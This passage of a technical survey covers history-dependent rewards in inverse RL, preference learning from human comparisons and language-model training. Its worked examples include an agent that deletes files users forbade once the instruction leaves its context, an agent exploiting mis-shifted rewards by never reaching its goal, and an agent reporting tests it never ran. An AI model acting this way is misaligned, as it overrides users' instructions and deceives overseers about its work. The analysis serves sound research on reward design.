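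*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for several agents that share a reward but face different transitions. A reward recovered this way can be used to train optimal policies in other environments. The result assumes that the agents follow the entropy model exactly, which real people don't.

There may also be no shared reward, in which case the data refute the description instead of completing it. Suppose the owner runs three trials. In each, the robot starts outside two rooms, enters one, and stays there until the trial ends. It has to give up a unit of battery charge to enter one of the rooms, but none to enter the other.

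| Free room | Room that costs battery | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen | office | office |
| hall | kitchen | kitchen |
| office | hall | hall |

Let c be the value to the robot of the battery charge it spends on each move, and let K, H and O be the values of staying in the kitchen, hall and office. If c is positive, the choices require O − c ≥ K, K − c ≥ H and H − c ≥ O. Adding these gives −3c ≥ 0, which is impossible, so no reward on rooms fits the choices. The robot can't be indifferent between the rooms, because it spent charge each time. A preference for travelling in circles doesn't explain the choices either, since each trial starts afresh and the robot enters only one room. The observer could still treat the office in the first trial and the office in the third as different states, but only by abandoning the list of states fixed before the trials began.

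## How does dependence on the past arise in learned reward models and language-model training?

An observer who infers a reward from a robot's behaviour must decide in advance what counts as a state. A designer who learns a reward from people's judgements must decide this too, along with how the rewards of separate steps combine into one judgement. The usual method is to give each step its own reward and add them up.

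### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces a hand-written reward with one fitted to people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip they preferred. A neural network gives every step a reward r̂(s, a), and the model of the person's choice is

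P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σ_A r̂ − Σ_B r̂))

where Σ_A r̂ is the sum of the rewards in clip A. This is a logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. Meanwhile the agent learns from the predicted rewards and produces new clips to compare. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

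People could also mark two clips as impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues left those pairs out of the data, so the fitted reward ranks even clips that people could not compare.

The formula builds in the additivity axiom, because what a step contributes doesn't depend on the steps before it. Christiano and colleagues noted that, without discounting, the model also assumes people are indifferent to when things happen in a clip. They mentioned that a network whose reward depends on the whole sequence of observations might handle dependence on the past. In their Atari experiments, the reward already depended on the last four observations.

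Even when the formula is right, comparisons don't fully determine the reward. If all clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predictions. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still sums rewards over steps, makes the more general point that comparisons don't determine a unique reward for each step.

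### A judge who remembers the best and last moments

Psychologists have found that people often judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. This is called the peak-end rule. Suppose a judge watches clips of a robot serving diners and scores each clip by the average of its best and last moments.

| Clip | Quality of its three moments | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| steady | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
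| strong finish | 0, 0, 8 | 8 |
| strong start | 8, 0, 0 | 4 |

Suppose also that her choices follow the logistic formula, with these scores in place of the sums. She then chooses the strong finish over the steady clip 95% of the time, but the strong start over the steady clip only 27% of the time. An additive model must give the strong finish and the strong start the same total, because they contain the same moments. If the data include both comparisons equally often, the model's best prediction is 61% for each. It also predicts an even split between the strong finish and the strong start, although she chooses the strong finish 98% of the time.

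The error matters once an agent learns from the fitted reward. If the agent discounts later rewards at all, and the model assigns a higher reward to the great moment than to the poor ones, the agent will put the great moment first, which is the order the judge likes least.

A model with memory can fit this judge's scores by recording only the best moment so far and the latest one. Each reward is the change in her score. The strong finish gets rewards of 0, 0 and 8, while the strong start gets 8, −4 and 0.

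It is a separate question whether the designer should fit a person's judgements so closely. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) mention the peak-end rule among several biases that could make judgements depend on the past, but add that this dependence could also reflect rational preferences. If a diner's comparisons depend mostly on how the evening ends, she may really care most about the ending or may have forgotten the middle, and the designer cannot tell which from her comparisons alone.

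### Comparing models with and without memory

Early and colleagues measured how much worse an additive model performs when judgements depend on the past. They built five tasks in which the state omits information that the reward depends on. In one, treasure earns nothing until the agent has collected a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. In another, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. A program labelled each trajectory with its total return instead of comparing trajectories.

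On the key task, the additive network's mean squared error in predicting returns was 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three networks with memory. Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, adding the reward network's memory to each agent's state. Agents that had the true reward but lacked that memory did badly. Because the tasks were designed to make an additive model fail, the results show how large its error can be, but not how people judge.

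In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used real judgements, which they made themselves by comparing clips. In their model, the reward for a step depends on the clip so far, and each step also has a weight that depends on the whole clip. A clip's score is the weighted sum Σₜ wₜr̂ₜ, so a critical moment can count for more. They fitted this model and two simpler ones to the same comparisons, then trained agents on each model's rewards. The table gives the agents' average scores over four tasks per group and eight training runs per task.

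| Tasks | Additive | With memory | With memory and weights | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ant robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Memory alone helped in two groups and hurt in the third, while the full model had the best average of the learned rewards in all three. But the models used different kinds of neural network, and the full model still did well when a program chose the clip with the higher summed reward. Those choices involve no dependence on the past, so part of the full model's advantage must come from something other than capturing that dependence. The policies in the main experiments also received only the current state, which limits what an agent can gain from a reward that depends on history.

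Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump. The reward for this trick has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed, and an agent whose reward depended only on the current state failed to learn it.

### Regret

People's choices can also depart from summed reward because people look ahead. Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and gets −1 for every step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, but most people would prefer the first.

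Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people go by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. Without chance, the regret of a clip that leads from s to s′ is

V∗(s) − (sum of rewards + V∗(s′))

The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Using regret in the logistic formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip. Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward. They also found that the rewards they learned using regret tended to produce better policies.

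Regret, however, doesn't depend on the past. For a single step, its negative is r + V∗(s′) − V∗(s), which is the original reward plus a shaping term with V∗ as the potential. An additive model therefore perfectly fits the choices of a judge who goes by regret, but the fitted numbers are advantages rather than the original rewards. An advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available.

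*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a designer uses these advantages as rewards. If they are exact, the optimal policies in a task that ends stay the same, as with any shaping. But comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine whether a constant has been added to every advantage. Suppose a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and the step back has an advantage of 0. If every fitted advantage is 1.5 too high, the agent earns 1 each time it takes these two steps, and without discounting it earns the most by never reaching the goal.

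Summed reward and regret predict the same human preference between two clips when the clips start in the same state, involve no chance and run to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead of short clips so that a poor model of human choice doesn't confound its results.

Most recent work still assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) calls this the most common model and attributes its appeal to its simplicity and the existing research built on it, but accepts that regret fits people's choices better. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people judge a clip partly by how they expect the agent's current policy to continue.

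*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower summed reward, because a high-scoring clip can look clumsy or indirect. This is weak evidence of dependence on the past, since clumsiness may be a property of single movements that the official reward leaves out. *RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton instead of human judges to compare the clips, so the order of events affects the comparisons by design. Its guarantee of a nearly optimal policy assumes that the learned reward can express the goal.

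### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This is a decision process with unusually simple parts:

- The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.
- An action is the choice of the next token.
- The transition appends that token to the text, with no chance involved.
- The process ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit.

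Suppose a reward model assigns a single score to a prompt and its finished answer. The reward is 0 for every token before the last, and the last token's reward is the score. This is a reward on states because the final state contains the whole text. An essay that defines a term before using it ends in a different state from one that uses the term first, so the reward can depend on the order. It can also represent the preferences of a judge who cares most about the best paragraph and the last one, since the score doesn't have to be a sum over paragraphs.

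Two finished answers to the same prompt also meet the conditions under which summed reward and regret agree. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* accordingly reports that 2024 work derived the main method of fine-tuning language models on human feedback by assuming either summed reward or regret.

Because the state is the whole history, a reward function over states can represent any ranking of answers. The reward model scores a new answer by generalising from the answers that people compared, and the Markov property does not constrain how it generalises.

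### When the context is cut or summarised

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When an agent works on a long task, the software around it may have to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. The context, which serves as the state, then no longer contains the full history, so two histories that call for different actions can produce the same context.

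Suppose one user in ten begins by forbidding the agent to delete files. Much later, the agent has to choose whether to delete a file. Deleting it earns a reward of 1 if the user allows it and −5 if the user has forbidden it, and leaving it alone earns 0. An agent that can still read the instruction deletes only when allowed, and earns 0.9 on average. If the instruction has dropped out of the context, always deleting earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average and never deleting earns 0. The agent therefore maximizes expected reward by deleting files for every user, including those who forbade it. If a summary of the earlier context kept one bit recording whether the user had forbidden deletion, the agent would earn 0.5 more per decision on average.

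The chatbot that Kar and colleagues describe is in a similar position, because it keeps only a summary of the conversation. At each step, a memory rule ν chooses a new internal state mₜ from the previous one, the last action aₜ₋₁ and the new observation oₜ. A policy φ then chooses an action from mₜ alone. Both choices can be random, so updating the memory works like a second kind of action. If H is the last step, the gradient of the expected return J, the direction of change in the networks' parameters that increases J fastest, is

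∇J = E[ Σₜ (rₜ + … + r_H) ∇(log ν(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) + log φ(aₜ | mₜ)) ]

Training on this formula makes a memory update or an action more likely when high rewards follow it. For example, if agents that record the ban on deleting files get higher rewards later, recording it becomes more likely. The formula omits rewards from before step t because nothing the agent does at t can affect them. Rewards may depend on the full history, so a trainer who has the whole transcript could use history-dependent rewards to train an agent that sees only a summary.

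Kar and colleagues didn't test this on language models. Their tasks were small, such as navigating a maze with 11 positions or treating simulated patients whose accumulated toxicity the agent can't see. The gradient estimates are also noisy. A common way to reduce such noise is to estimate the expected later reward separately, but here it depends on the entire history, and they know of no efficient way to estimate it.

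A reward that depends on an early event doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to remember it. In another of Malegaonkar and colleagues' tasks, an object near the start determines the correct turn at a distant junction, and the agent has to go and look at it. With a reward only for success, three of the five networks with memory turned correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. One of the exploration bonuses raised their success rates by 0.42 to 0.48.

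### Events outside the transcript

Even a complete transcript can leave out something that matters. Suppose a company asks an agent to make sure a customer gets exactly one invoice, and a colleague may already have posted one. The agent's transcript is the same whether or not the colleague did, but the agent should send the invoice only if the colleague didn't. A better summary of the transcript can't help, because the text doesn't record what the colleague did. The agent has to check the company's records or, if it can't, choose whichever action is better on average.

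A reward model that reads only an agent's final report gives the same score to an agent that ran the tests and to one that wrote an identical report without running them. If the scorer runs the tests itself, the reward depends on the state of the program rather than on a claim about it.

### The best of several attempts

Dependence on the past can also come from how a trainer or evaluator counts attempts. In code generation and theorem proving, evaluators often let a language model produce K answers and count only the best one. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, note that training for a single attempt does worse on this measure, and that recent work therefore trains for it directly. If Gᵢ is the total reward of attempt i, the objective is

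E[max(G₁, …, G_K)]

Every attempt starts from the same state and has ordinary rewards on states. History matters only because the objective is the maximum over attempts, so the value of an attempt depends on the best result so far.

In their example, an agent has two attempts and two methods. The safe method scores ½ but fails with a small probability ε, and the risky method scores 1 with probability ¼ and otherwise 0. A plan that uses each method once, whatever happens, has an expected best score of 5/8 − 3ε/8. An agent that tries the safe method first can do better. If it succeeds, the agent has nothing to lose and takes the risk. If it fails, the agent tries the safe method again. The expected best score is then

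(1 − ε) × 5/8 + ε × (1 − ε)/2 = 5/8 − ε/8 − ε²/2

which is higher for any ε between 0 and ½. At ε = 0.1, the options compare as follows.

| Plan for two attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| risky both times | 0.438 |
| safe both times | 0.495 |
| independent attempts, each risky with probability 0.38 | 0.530 |
| one of each, fixed in advance | 0.588 |
| safe first, then risky only after a success | 0.608 |

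The third row shows the best that independent attempts from a single policy can do. A language model makes such attempts when it answers the same prompt several times without seeing its earlier answers. Poiani and colleagues prove that the advantage of using the history doesn't vanish as K grows. For large K, the best policy that uses the history scores, in some tasks, at least about 1.24 times as much as the best policy that knows only the state, the step and the attempt number.

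Poiani and colleagues prove that the agent needs only two numbers in addition to the state, the step and the attempt number: the best return from earlier attempts, M, and the reward gathered so far in the current attempt. Without either one, the agent can lose value in some tasks. As with risk-sensitive objectives, adding these numbers to the state turns the goal into an ordinary sum of rewards. At the end of each attempt with return G, the agent gets max(G − M, 0), the amount, if any, by which it beat its previous best. After a safe success, another safe attempt is worth nothing and a risky one is worth ¼ × ½ = 0.125. After a failure, a safe attempt is worth 0.45 and a risky one 0.25.

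This objective is harder to learn and to plan for. Finding an exact best action can be computationally intractable, but rounding the rewards makes a nearly optimal plan feasible. Learning a nearly optimal policy takes roughly K times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. Attempts that depend on each other also can't run in parallel, as independent attempts can.

The example works only if a proof can receive a middling score. If a proof is either right or wrong and the agent has the odds of success for each method, earlier attempts don't affect what it should do next, because a success can't be improved on and a failure doesn't change which method is best. A language model rarely has those odds, so it can still learn from a failed proof which approaches are unlikely to work.
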